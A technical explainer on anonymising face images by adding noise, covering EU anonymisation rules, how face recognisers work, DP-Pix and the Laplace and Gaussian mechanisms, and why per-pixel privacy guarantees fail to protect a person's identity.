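# Adding noise to face images: privacy, re-identification and the value of the images as training data

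## What does it mean to anonymise a face image by adding noise?

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding a few brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. To anonymise the people in a set of photographs by adding noise, a publisher finds each face, adds a random number to the value of every pixel in it (or every small block of pixels), and releases the altered picture in place of the original. The random numbers often come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, because this kind of noise can provide a mathematical privacy guarantee called differential privacy. A little noise makes the picture grainy, but Croft, Sack and Shi (2021) observe in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* that enough noise for a strong guarantee leaves something that no longer looks like a human face.

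Adding noise to a face image is meant to prevent re-identification, which means working out which person an anonymised image shows. But the noise randomly alters the whole face, including whatever the publisher hoped to keep, so a model trained on the noised images has less to learn from.

### Why publishers anonymise faces

Many image datasets come from streets, news articles and the web, and the people in them have often not consented to appear. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes how publishers usually deal with this. A detector finds the faces and licence plates, and a second program obscures them. Google Street View works this way. Any face the detector misses is left unobscured.

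Under recital 26 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, data protection rules do not apply to anonymous information. To decide whether a person is identifiable under the same recital, one has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the holder of the data or by anyone else, in light of objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available and how technology is developing.

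In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft interpretation of this test for public consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero. A re-identification technique counts even if the recipient of a dataset could not use it, as long as they could easily hire somebody who can. The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. If some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the publisher has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. Data that was once anonymous can also become personal again as re-identification techniques improve.

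The EDPB is wary of noise in particular. It considers it hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to stop someone linking a record to a person, since noisy data "may leak information in unexpected ways". This standard is awkward for a public face dataset, because anyone may download it and the publisher cannot recall the copies when a better recogniser comes out. The GDPR's definition of personal data, which underlies the standard, looks fairly stable for now. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to defend that definition in upcoming negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law.

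### How a face recogniser works

The obvious way to identify someone from a photograph of their face is to use a face recogniser, a model (nowadays a neural network) that turns a picture of a face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the face. Several widely used recognisers produce 512 numbers. Developers train a recogniser on photographs with identity labels, such as the 494,414 images of 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, a common training set. Training adjusts the network until embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The trained recogniser also works on people who were not in the training set, because it only has to compute embeddings for new faces and measure the distances between them.

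Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compare two faces by scaling each embedding to length one and taking their inner product. The result is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The higher it is, the more likely the pictures show the same person.

Such a score can be used for verification or identification. Verification means deciding whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. The system compares the pair's score with a threshold τ and accepts the pair if the score is higher. Identification means searching a gallery of known people for the best match to one picture. In the closed-set version, the person is certain to be in the gallery. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) from NIST, the US standards institute, uses slightly different terms, calling a search with a threshold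 "identification" and a search without one "investigation".

The usual measure for closed-set identification is rank-1 accuracy, the share of query pictures for which the top match in the gallery is the right person. How this compares with guessing depends on the size of the gallery. An accuracy of 5% is no better than guessing when the gallery has 20 people, but it is a privacy problem when the gallery has 10,000, because it is 500 times better than guessing.

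For verification, researchers collect genuine pairs (two pictures of one person) and impostor pairs (pictures of two different people), and compute two rates. The true accept rate has this definition in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026), and the false accept rate is its counterpart for impostors:

$$\text{TAR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs with similarity}>\tau}{\text{all genuine pairs}},\qquad \text{FAR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs with similarity}>\tau}{\text{all impostor pairs}}$$

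Lowering the threshold τ raises both the true accept rate and the false accept rate, so a true accept rate means little by itself. Researchers therefore fix the false accept rate first, at a value such as 1% or 0.01%, find the threshold that produces it, and report the true accept rate there. (Some papers write "match" for "accept".) A recogniser whose scores were unrelated to identity would have a true accept rate equal to the false accept rate. The best current recognisers wrongly reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 0.01%, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models. The same paper points out that a false accept rate this low is statistically unreliable on a small test set. Labeled Faces in the Wild, probably the best-known benchmark, has 3,000 impostor pairs, so 0.01% corresponds to less than one pair.

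Rank-1 accuracy and the true accept rate can differ widely. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the nearest picture is of the right person, while the true accept rate is the share of genuine pairs whose similarity clears one common threshold. Genuine pairs that look unalike can miss that threshold even when searches succeed. Rubab and colleagues rotated embeddings from one recogniser to line up with those of another, then matched across the two. On a set of frontal portraits, rank-1 accuracy was 98.5%, while the true accept rate at a 1% false accept rate was 68.4%. An anonymisation method that lowers the true accept rate may therefore still let someone identify people by searching a gallery.

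### The main ways to hide a face

Masking covers the face with a black box. Mahloujifar and colleagues, who call it cropping, rate it the most private option because nothing of the face is left, though a footballer's shirt and number may still identify the player. Blurring replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This spreads the information out more than it removes it, and attackers can exploit that. Gaussian blur, unlike Gaussian noise, is not random. Pixelisation divides the face into square blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value, so an 8 × 8 grid leaves 64 colours and no finer detail.

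The k-same methods average the faces of different people instead of neighbouring pixels. In the original version, the publisher aligns the faces by their features, sorts them into clusters of at least k similar faces, and replaces each face with its cluster's average. Even an attacker who finds the right cluster can only guess among its members, so the chance of naming the right person is at most 1/k, or 10% for k = 10. Plain averaging produces ghostly double features where the faces do not quite line up. A later variant, k-same-M, avoids this by averaging the settings of a face model instead of the pixels. Another, k-same-select, clusters men and women separately, or smiling and neutral faces, so that the average keeps that attribute. K-same-furthest groups faces that look unlike each other.

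*FDeID-Toolbox* (2026) compared 17 methods and found that k-same-select and k-same-furthest gave the strongest privacy, holding recognisers to a verification accuracy of about 50–58%, where guessing gives 50%. But the 1/k bound rests on assumptions about what the attacker knows, and Croft and colleagues argue that these are often unrealistic. Suppose two publishers each release an averaged face that includes the same woman, but each averages her with different people. An attacker who knows the members of both clusters can rule out everyone who is not in both, which may leave only her. Background knowledge also weakens the protection, because an attacker who can rule out eight of ten candidates has a 50% chance of guessing the right one. The averaged images are also less useful for training a recogniser, because k people who share one face provide no examples of how they differ.

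Blurring or pixelising a picture twice with the same settings gives identical results, so an attacker can put a candidate's photograph through the same process and look for a match. Random noise changes the output every time, and many different faces could have produced any given result. A guarantee for noise is therefore a statement about probabilities. Publishers can also combine methods, as in DP-Pix, which pixelises the face and then adds noise to each block.

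The newest family of methods replaces the face with an artificial one from a generative model, keeping features such as expression or head pose. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, describes these as the most sophisticated and as having the best visual quality. It also includes adversarial perturbations, small changes that an algorithm computes to fool a recogniser. Researchers often call these "noise" too, but they target particular weaknesses of a recogniser, unlike random draws from a Laplace distribution.

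### What the images are still good for

The literature calls whatever survives anonymisation "utility", and uses the word for at least three different things.

One measure of an anonymised face image is how it looks. This matters on social media, where Croft and colleagues note that users strongly dislike black rectangles over faces. Another is whether existing models still get the same answers from it. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on the original face and on the anonymised one, and scores how well the two outputs agree. It does this separately for age, expression, direction of gaze and even pulse, which software can estimate from tiny changes in skin colour on video. An image's appearance is a poor guide to these scores. One adversarial method left visible noise on the face and still scored 0.80 out of 1 for the pulse signal, while another made invisible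 changes and scored 0.57.

The remaining sense is whether a new model can learn from the images. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this the relevant sense for datasets meant for training models, and measure it by training a model on the obscured pictures and testing it on standard benchmarks. The result can differ a lot from an existing model's score, because a recogniser trained only on clean faces may fail on noised ones just because they are unfamiliar, while a model trained on noised faces can adapt to them. Attackers can use the same adaptation in a parrot attack, where they train a classifier on labelled faces that went through the same anonymisation. A new model's result also depends on the pictures it is used on after training. Switching from noised faces to clean ones is harder for the model than working with matched noise, where the noise is of the same kind in training and in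 use.

"Recognition" causes a similar confusion, because it can be the threat or the purpose. For a dataset of street scenes meant to teach a model about body posture, recognition is only a threat, and the publisher could accept every face becoming unrecognisable as long as the bodies stayed clear. Most of the field assumes a case like this, and the definition of de-identification in Wei and colleagues' survey requires only that "non-identity attributes" remain usable. But a face recogniser has to learn about identity from its training data, so noise that makes two people harder to tell apart also removes examples of how people differ.

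The conflict in that second case is not quite total, because an attacker wants to connect one particular picture with one named person, while a developer wants general knowledge of how faces vary, to apply to other people. The developer might in principle get that knowledge from many noisy images, none of them identifiable on its own. But a recogniser needs labels showing which pictures are of the same person, so the publisher has to release the noised faces in groups, and an attacker can then combine the evidence in a group. If a group contained n copies of one photograph with independent noise on each, averaging them would cut the typical size of the noise by a factor of √n. Different photographs of one person do not average so neatly, but they still give an attacker more information than one picture. The EDPB similarly counts everything in a dataset that is known to relate to one individual,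 including images, as a single record, and regards larger records as more likely to be unique.

### Noise on the images and noise in the training

A publisher can also keep the photographs private and release only a trained model. The standard technique for this is DP-SGD, a differentially private form of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary procedure for training neural networks. At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of B images, computes for each one a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the network to do better on that image), and moves the network along the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, so that no single image can pull too hard, and then adds random noise to the sum:

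$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C(g_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here σ sets the strength of the noise, but the images stay clean. The procedure limits how much one person's presence in the training data can change the finished model. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that it requires a trusted party to hold the raw photographs. Publishing noised images does not require trusting whoever trains the model, and it lets other people use the pictures for purposes the publisher did not foresee.

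A published photograph has to carry enough noise to protect the person in it without help from any other picture. In DP-SGD, the whole batch shares one draw of noise. After averaging, the typical size of that noise in each coordinate is σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping norm and B is the batch size. With σ and C fixed, a batch ten times larger therefore has a tenth of the noise in its average gradient. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe differentially private release of data as very challenging in general, with good results only in fairly restricted settings such as tables. A recogniser that stays accurate when trained with DP-SGD is therefore not evidence that one could learn equally well from noised photographs.

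## How much noise does the Laplace mechanism add to an image?

A publisher who wants a differential privacy guarantee must calculate the amount of noise from two numbers, ε and the sensitivity. The publisher picks ε. The sensitivity depends on what the publisher releases and on which pictures should be hard to tell apart.

### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, define it for a mechanism M, meaning any procedure that turns private data x into a random output M(x). The mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

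$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

In their setting the inputs are databases, and two databases are neighbours if one is the other plus a single person's record. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped, so neither input can make any output more than e^ε times as likely as the other does. This factor is about 1.65 for ε = 0.5, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5. If an attacker initially thinks x and x′ are equally likely, then after seeing the output they can be at most 62% sure of the right one for ε = 0.5, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

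Ordinary blurring and pixelisation are deterministic, so they fail this definition for every ε. Some outputs are certain for one picture and impossible for its neighbour, so the ratio of the two probabilities has no finite bound. Dwork and colleagues note that a mechanism needs no randomness if it ignores its input. A black box over the whole face is an example.

### Why a scale of Δ/ε is enough

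The Laplace distribution with scale λ has the density

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}e^{-|y|/\lambda}$$

Laplace noise with scale λ has a mean of zero, an average absolute value of λ and a standard deviation of √2·λ. Moving a distance t along the axis changes the density by a factor of at most e^(t/λ), and the privacy guarantee depends on this property.

Let f(x) be the list of numbers that the publisher wants to release, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Its sensitivity Δ is the largest total change between neighbours, adding up the changes in all the numbers:

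$$\Delta=\max_{x,x'\ \text{neighbours}}\ \sum_i |f_i(x)-f_i(x')|$$

The Laplace mechanism adds a separate draw of noise to each number. For any particular output z, the ratio between its densities under x and under x′ is

$$\prod_i\frac{e^{-|z_i-f_i(x)|/\lambda}}{e^{-|z_i-f_i(x')|/\lambda}}\ \le\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i|f_i(x)-f_i(x')|}{\lambda}\right)\ \le\ e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality, and the second uses the definition of Δ. Setting λ = Δ/ε makes the bound e^ε, and integrating over the outputs in a set S gives the definition above.

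The Laplace mechanism works very well for counting people. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε however many people are in the database. With ε = 0.5, a count of 10,000 is typically off by about 2. A pixel value comes from a single image, so replacing that image can change the value by its full range. If the pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, its sensitivity is 255, and at ε = 1 the average size of the noise equals the whole range from black to white.

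### DP-Pix step by step

Using the Laplace mechanism on photographs requires a definition of which images are neighbours. *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (Liyue Fan, 2018) proposes that two greyscale images are neighbours if they have the same dimensions and differ in at most m pixels, where the publisher chooses m. Fan estimates that about 360 pixels cover a pedestrian, a van or a sign in one street scene, and that about 120 cover the area around the eyes in a portrait from the AT&T database, which has 400 face pictures of 92 × 112 pixels. Fan's default is m = 16, far too few pixels to cover the difference between two people's portraits.

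The simplest method adds Laplace noise to every pixel. The two images being compared can differ in up to m pixels, each by up to 255, so the sensitivity is 255m. With m = 16 the sensitivity is 4,080, and with ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 8,160. All 10,304 pixels of an AT&T portrait need noise of this scale, because the guarantee has to hold wherever the 16 differing pixels are.

DP-Pix reduces the sensitivity by averaging first. If one pixel in a block of b × b pixels changes by 255, the block's average changes by only 255/b². The total change for m pixels is then at most 255m/b², whether they lie in one block or in many. The procedure is short:

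1. Divide the image into blocks of b × b pixels.
2. Compute the average value of each block.
3. For each block, draw a number from a Laplace distribution with scale 255m/(b²ε) and add it to the average.
4. Give every pixel in the block the result, after moving anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 255 down to 255.

The table below shows how much noise the Laplace mechanism would add to an AT&T portrait with m = 16 and ε = 0.5. The last column gives the chance that the noise turns a mid-grey block completely black or completely white.

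| Block width b | Blocks in the portrait | Sensitivity | Laplace scale | Standard deviation | Mid-grey turns black or white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no blocks) | 10,304 | 4,080 | 8,160 | 11,540 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 644 | 255 | 510 | 721 | 77.9% |
| 8 | 168 | 63.8 | 127.5 | 180 | 36.8% |
| 16 | 42 | 15.9 | 31.9 | 45 | 1.8% |

If the image isn't divided into blocks, the noise leaves nothing recognisable. A pixel that was white in the original has a 50% chance of coming out white, and a pixel that was black has a 48.5% chance of coming out white. At b = 16, Fan's default, the image is reduced to 42 grey squares before the noise is added, and the noise is moderate. Each block has about a 13% chance of being off by more than 64 grey levels, so five or six of the 42 are likely to be. This agrees with Fan's description of the output as close to ordinary pixelisation except in a few cells.

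Averaging each 16 × 16 block before adding noise divides the standard deviation of the noise by 256. If the publisher added noise to every pixel first and averaged afterwards, the 256 independent draws in a block would partly cancel, but the standard deviation would fall only by a factor of 16, from 11,540 to 721.

An image 92 pixels wide does not divide evenly into 16-pixel blocks, so the last column of blocks is only 12 pixels wide. Fan's formula still divides each block's sum by b², which keeps the sensitivity at 255m/b². A program that took the true average of the 192 pixels in each narrower block and added the same noise would have a higher sensitivity there, and its real ε would be about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

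### Clipping and other processing afterwards

Clipping, which moves values back into the range 0–255, biases the noise. Laplace noise is as likely to be negative as positive, but a black block cannot become darker. With the settings above, black blocks come out 16 levels too light on average at b = 16 and 100 levels too light at b = 4. White blocks come out too dark by the same amounts.

Clipping can also make heavy noise look harmless. In *Differential Privacy for Image Publication*, Fan (2019) added noise to MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, and found a range of settings in which more noise gave a lower mean squared error. Fan's explanation is that clipping removes much of the noise when the true pixel values are already black or white. Structural similarity, which compares patterns of light and dark as well as brightness, consistently got worse with more noise, so it is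 the safer measure for images like these.

Clipping does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Let g be any function of the released picture. The processed picture g(M(x)) is in a set S exactly when M(x) is in the set of pictures that g maps into S. That is also a set of outputs of M, so the original inequality covers it. Dwork and colleagues prove the same for a randomized g. So g can be a blur, a compression program or a neural network, as long as it does not use the original photograph.

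Fan used this rule to build DP-Blur, which runs DP-Pix with blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges the result to the original size and then applies a strong Gaussian blur. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) uses it to remove some of the noise. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation w, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each noisy value by w²/(w² + σ²) gives the best estimate of the true one and multiplies the mean squared error by the same factor, so the error halves if w and σ are equal.

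An attacker can do this too. The formal guarantee stays the same because it already allows for the best possible processing of the picture, but a particular recogniser may do much better once the picture has been cleaned up. Reilly and Fan, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, give an example with Snow, a method that turns randomly chosen pixels grey. When Snow greyed a fifth of the pixels in photographs of eyes, an iris recognition program matched 10% of the photographs to the right person. After a median filter replaced each pixel with the middle value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, the program matched 77%. A low success rate for one recogniser on the unfiltered output is therefore weak evidence of privacy.

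### Choosing the block size

Larger blocks need less noise but destroy more detail. Before clipping, the two effects simply add up, because the noise is independent of the picture. The mean squared error per pixel is

$$\text{error}(b)=V(b)+2\left(\frac{255m}{b^2\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

where V(b) is the average variance of the pixels within a block, in other words the detail lost by averaging. V(b) generally grows with b. The second term is the variance of the Laplace noise, and it falls very fast, by a factor of 16 each time b doubles. With a large ε the noise is minor and small blocks are best. As ε gets smaller, the lowest error moves to larger blocks.

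For m = 16 and ε = 0.5, blocks with b = 4 or b = 8 give a larger total error than b = 16 for any picture. The noise variance is 520,200 at b = 4, about 32,500 at b = 8 and about 2,000 at b = 16. V(b) cannot exceed 127.5², or about 16,256, because that is the largest variance that values between 0 and 255 can have. Even if averaging over 16 × 16 blocks destroyed all the detail, the total error would therefore be lower than at b = 8. Increasing b to 32 removes only about another 1,900 of noise variance and leaves a face of 12 blocks, so whether it is an improvement depends on the picture.

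Reilly and Fan tested a range of block sizes on eye photographs of 640 × 480 pixels and on the AT&T faces. On the eye photographs, structural similarity was highest at b = 10 for ε = 0.1 and at b = 4 for ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Above ε = 1, smaller blocks were always better. The formula predicts this pattern, but the best block sizes are not the same for every m. At ε = 0.5, a 4 × 4 block needs a noise scale of 32 when m = 1 and 510 when m = 16.

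These measures also compare the whole noised image with the original. A recogniser may depend much more on the eyes than on the forehead, so the block size with the lowest error may not be the best for training.

### Laplace or Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is the usual alternative. It cannot satisfy the definition above for any ε, because its tails fall off so quickly that the ratio between two shifted curves grows without limit far from the centre. It satisfies a weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ:

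$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta$$

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A mechanism that published the original photograph with probability δ and a black square otherwise would satisfy this inequality even with ε = 0. With δ = 0.00001 and a million photographs, it would expose about ten people completely. The definition alone does not rule out such a mechanism, although Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

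Gaussian noise depends on a different sensitivity, Δ₂, which is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between f(x) and f(x′) instead of the sum of the changes. The classical formula, valid for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation at

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta_2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Balle and Wang showed that this is more noise than necessary. They derived an exact condition, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

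$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_2}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta_2}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta_2}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta_2}\right)\le\delta$$

A computer can quickly find the smallest σ that meets it. In their experiments this removed at least a third of the noise variance.

For a single number, Laplace noise is still much smaller than Gaussian noise. In *The magic of Gaussian noise*, the privacy blogger Ted compares the two for a count with sensitivity 1, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and gets a standard deviation of 1.4 for Laplace noise and 3.7 for Gaussian noise. But if one person can change k different counts by 1 each, Laplace noise grows in proportion to k and Gaussian noise only in proportion to √k, so Gaussian noise is smaller from k = 8 onwards.

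In DP-Pix, whether Gaussian noise can be smaller than Laplace noise depends on how many blocks can change completely. When m is no larger than b², all m pixels can fall into a single block, so the two sensitivities are both 255m/b² and Gaussian noise has no advantage. With Fan's defaults and δ = 0.00001, the exact condition gives Gaussian noise a standard deviation of about 112 grey levels, against 45 for Laplace noise. If the guarantee had to cover any change to the whole portrait, all 42 blocks could go from black to white. Gaussian noise would then be smaller, with a standard deviation of about 6,200 at ε = 1 against 15,100 for Laplace noise, but either amount would wipe out the picture.

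Laplace and Gaussian noise also look different. In a million draws, about 849 Laplace values should lie more than five standard deviations from zero, while the Gaussian values would probably all stay within that distance. Laplace noise therefore produces more blocks with very large errors among others that are nearly right. *REAEDP* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) added both kinds to a synthetic 64 × 64 image, found similar image quality at each ε tried, and concluded that either is suitable for releasing images. One synthetic image is weak evidence for that, and the calculation for DP-Pix shows that the better choice can change with m and b.

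### Colour images

A colour picture has three values per pixel, usually for red, green and blue. Fan suggests treating each colour as a separate greyscale image, but Dwork and colleagues prove that the ε values of several differentially private outputs from the same data add up, so running DP-Pix on each colour with ε = 0.5 gives a total of 1.5. Reilly and Fan point out that the publisher has to split the budget to keep the total at 0.5, which leaves a third for each colour. At b = 16 and m = 16, this raises the Laplace scale from 32 to 96 and the standard deviation from 45 to 135. Gaussian noise only has to grow by a factor of √3, since the sensitivity for three equal changes is √3 times the sensitivity for one. Releasing the picture in greyscale avoids the extra noise.

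The same addition applies to video, where one face appears in many frames. As a first solution, Fan proposes adding noise to the face in the first frame only and pasting the result over the face in every later frame.

The colour version of DP-Pix that Mahloujifar and colleagues tested for Meta uses far less noise than any of these calculations would require. It averages each face into a 4 × 4 grid, with three colour values per block, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 10 grey levels. To make any two faces nearly indistinguishable at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on those 48 values would need a standard deviation of about 26 on the same scale, about 650 times as much. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not claim standard differential privacy, which they consider stricter than hiding a face requires. They instead analyse how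 far the pictures of two different people overlap after the noise is added.

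## What does the privacy guarantee say about a person's identity?

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell neighbouring inputs apart, so a value of ε means little without a definition of neighbours. DP-Pix, with Fan's default of m = 16, treats two images as neighbours if they differ in at most 16 pixels. A portrait's neighbours therefore all show the same face, while a portrait of somebody else can differ in every pixel.

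### From 16 pixels to a whole face

A guarantee for 16 pixels does imply something about two whole faces. One can turn an AT&T portrait of Anna into one of Ben by replacing 16 of its 10,304 pixels at a time, which takes at most 10,304/16 = 644 steps. With ε = 0.5, each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, so all the steps together change it by at most

$$\left(e^{0.5}\right)^{644}=e^{322}\approx 10^{140}$$

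This extension of the guarantee to larger differences is called group privacy. Here the resulting bound is too weak to be useful in practice, because an attacker could pick the right portrait almost every time without violating it.

An all-black and an all-white picture reach this bound exactly. Real portraits are more alike, but the guarantee is still too weak to help. If each of the 42 block averages differs by 30 grey levels between Anna's portrait and Ben's, the largest possible ratio at a Laplace scale of 31.9 is e^39.5, or about 10^17.

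A weak bound does not prove that attacks succeed, but one can check whether a stronger one could be true. If DP-Pix gave ε = 0.5 for whole faces, an attacker who initially thought N people equally likely could name the right one with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+N-1}$$

This is 4.1% for the 40 people in the AT&T database, and Fan's own classifier was right 43.75% of the time.

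To protect the whole face at ε = 0.5, the publisher has to set m = 10,304, which raises the Laplace scale for 16 × 16 blocks from 31.9 to 20,528. About 99.4% of blocks then come out completely black or white, almost regardless of the original. Even the average brightness of the whole face, released alone, would need noise with a scale of 510, twice the range from black to white.

### Does a per-pixel guarantee stop linking?

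The smallest unit of protection is a single pixel. *LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) removes the coarse shading from a face and then randomly flips bits in each pixel, with a default ε of 20 per pixel. It aims for local differential privacy, in which the owner adds noise to the data before sharing it and the privacy inequality must hold for any two possible inputs.

They also state a limit on linking. The attacker receives a noised picture and a clean photograph and has to decide whether they show the same person. Guessing is right half the time, and the attacker's advantage is how far their success rate is from one half. According to Cao and colleagues,

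$$\text{advantage}\le\tfrac12\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$$

The formula is correct for any two inputs that ε covers, but in the proof those inputs are two possible values of a single pixel. The per-pixel ε is the sum of the budgets for that pixel's 24 bits (eight for each of three colour channels). But the attacker sees the whole image, which has 112 × 112 = 12,544 pixels. Adding up the budgets for all of them gives an ε of 250,880 for the image at the default setting.

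For ε = 20, the formula gives an advantage of 0.499999998. The largest possible advantage is 0.5, so the formula would set almost no limit even if it applied to whole images. Mistaking the ε for one pixel for the ε of the whole image matters more when the value is small. With ε = 1 per pixel, the formula seems to cap the attacker's success at 73%, but the total ε for the image is 12,544, so the guarantee doesn't provide that cap.

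Removing the shading before adding the noise weakens the guarantee for each original pixel. Because this step is public and deterministic, Cao and colleagues conclude that the guarantee still covers each original pixel, but the rule that processing cannot weaken privacy applies only to processing after the noise is added. The step subtracts the average of each 2 × 2 block from the four pixels in the block. If one original pixel becomes 40 levels brighter, its value after the subtraction rises by 30 and the other three fall by 10. Four noised pixels therefore carry information about one original pixel, and the bound for that pixel is 4 × 20 = 80. The total for the image stays at 250,880, which already counts every noised pixel.

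Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adding up over all pixels gives only a "loose" guarantee for the full image. They argue that independent bit flips destroy the contours and textures that identify a person, and report that their linking attack had an advantage of only 4.5 percentage points on Labeled Faces in the Wild. But neighbouring pixels in a face are similar, so a model can partly average out independent errors. Their recogniser, trained and tested on noised faces, was right for 99.75% of the pairs in the same benchmark, against 99.77% with clean faces. An attacker could add noise to the clean photograph with the public method and then compare the two noised pictures with such a recogniser, which should give an advantage of nearly 50 points.

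### Protecting a photograph or a person

A whole photograph is a more natural unit to protect than a pixel. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize differential privacy in image database*, object that adding noise to pixels does not necessarily protect one image within a database, and they want each image's contribution to the database to be hard to distinguish. But if a publisher releases every noised picture separately, replacing one photograph changes only one output, and the other pictures don't hide the change. Protecting one image then takes as much noise as making any two photographs nearly indistinguishable.

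Zhang and colleagues' method falls short of this. It summarises each image in d numbers and adds noise to each number with a budget of ε, so the total budget for the image is dε, or 20 when d = 20 and ε = 1. It also computes the summary and the noise scale from the private images without adding noise to either, and the total doesn't account for that.

In *RDP*, Ou, Liao and colleagues (2024) define neighbours as two face images of different people, which addresses identity directly. But their theorem is about the features a recogniser extracts from the picture, and the proof treats those features as changing in proportion to the noise. That approximation is good for small noise, but a small ε requires a lot of noise. The guarantee also cannot extend to the picture itself. If it did, then at ε = 0.2 someone holding the two original photographs could pick the right one at most 55% of the time.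 Ou and colleagues aim for pictures of very high visual quality, which anyone could match to the original by eye.

Protecting each photograph separately still leaves a person with many photographs exposed. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) defines *event-level privacy* using neighbouring databases that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. If each photograph is an event, someone who appears in ten of them has ten separate guarantees, and their ε values add up. Croft and colleagues count this as a strength, because the sum remains valid even when different publishers release the pictures without coordinating. But ten photographs with a whole-face ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of 5, which allows an attacker choosing between two people to be up to 99.3% sure.

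The table shows what ε = 0.5 means for an AT&T portrait in 16 × 16 blocks, depending on how many pixels may differ between neighbours. The last column covers all ten of each person's photographs in the database.

| Pixels that may differ | Laplace scale | ε for two different faces | ε for ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5,152 | 51,520 |
| 16 | 31.9 | 322 | 3,220 |
| 120 (the area around the eyes) | 239 | 43 | 430 |
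| 10,304 (the whole face) | 20,528 | 0.5 | 5 |

Training sets for recognisers often have more photographs per person. CASIA-WebFace averages about 47, so keeping each person's total ε at 0.5 would require an ε of about 0.011 for each photograph and 47 times as much noise. If the publisher accepts a small δ, a more refined theorem gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of photographs, but only when each ε is small. For 47 photographs at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the total is about 24, which is no better than simple addition.

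### What full protection would leave to learn

Making any two photographs nearly indistinguishable hides everything in them, including pose, expression and glasses. Suppose a publisher releases only one fact per photograph, whether the person wears glasses. Flipping each answer with probability 37.8% gives ε = 0.5. If about half the people wear glasses, a researcher can still estimate the true share, but needs about 17 times as many photographs for the same precision as without flipping. If the publisher releases 42 such facts per photograph and divides the same total ε equally among them, the researcher needs about 28,000 times as many.

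The main argument for weaker guarantees is that local differential privacy needs massive amounts of data to be useful. *Profile-Based Privacy for Locally Private Computations* (Geumlek and Chaudhuri, 2019) cites lower bounds showing this. A publisher who only wants to hide who is in a picture may not need to hide everything else.

### Guarantees that depend on distance

Metric privacy allows two inputs to be easier to distinguish the further apart they are. In the definition that *Directional Privacy for Deep Learning* (2022) uses, a mechanism has to satisfy

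$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

for all inputs x and x′, where d is a measure of distance. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which d counts the rows that differ between two databases, as *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) explains. With geographical distance, a phone user could reveal which city they are in but not which street.

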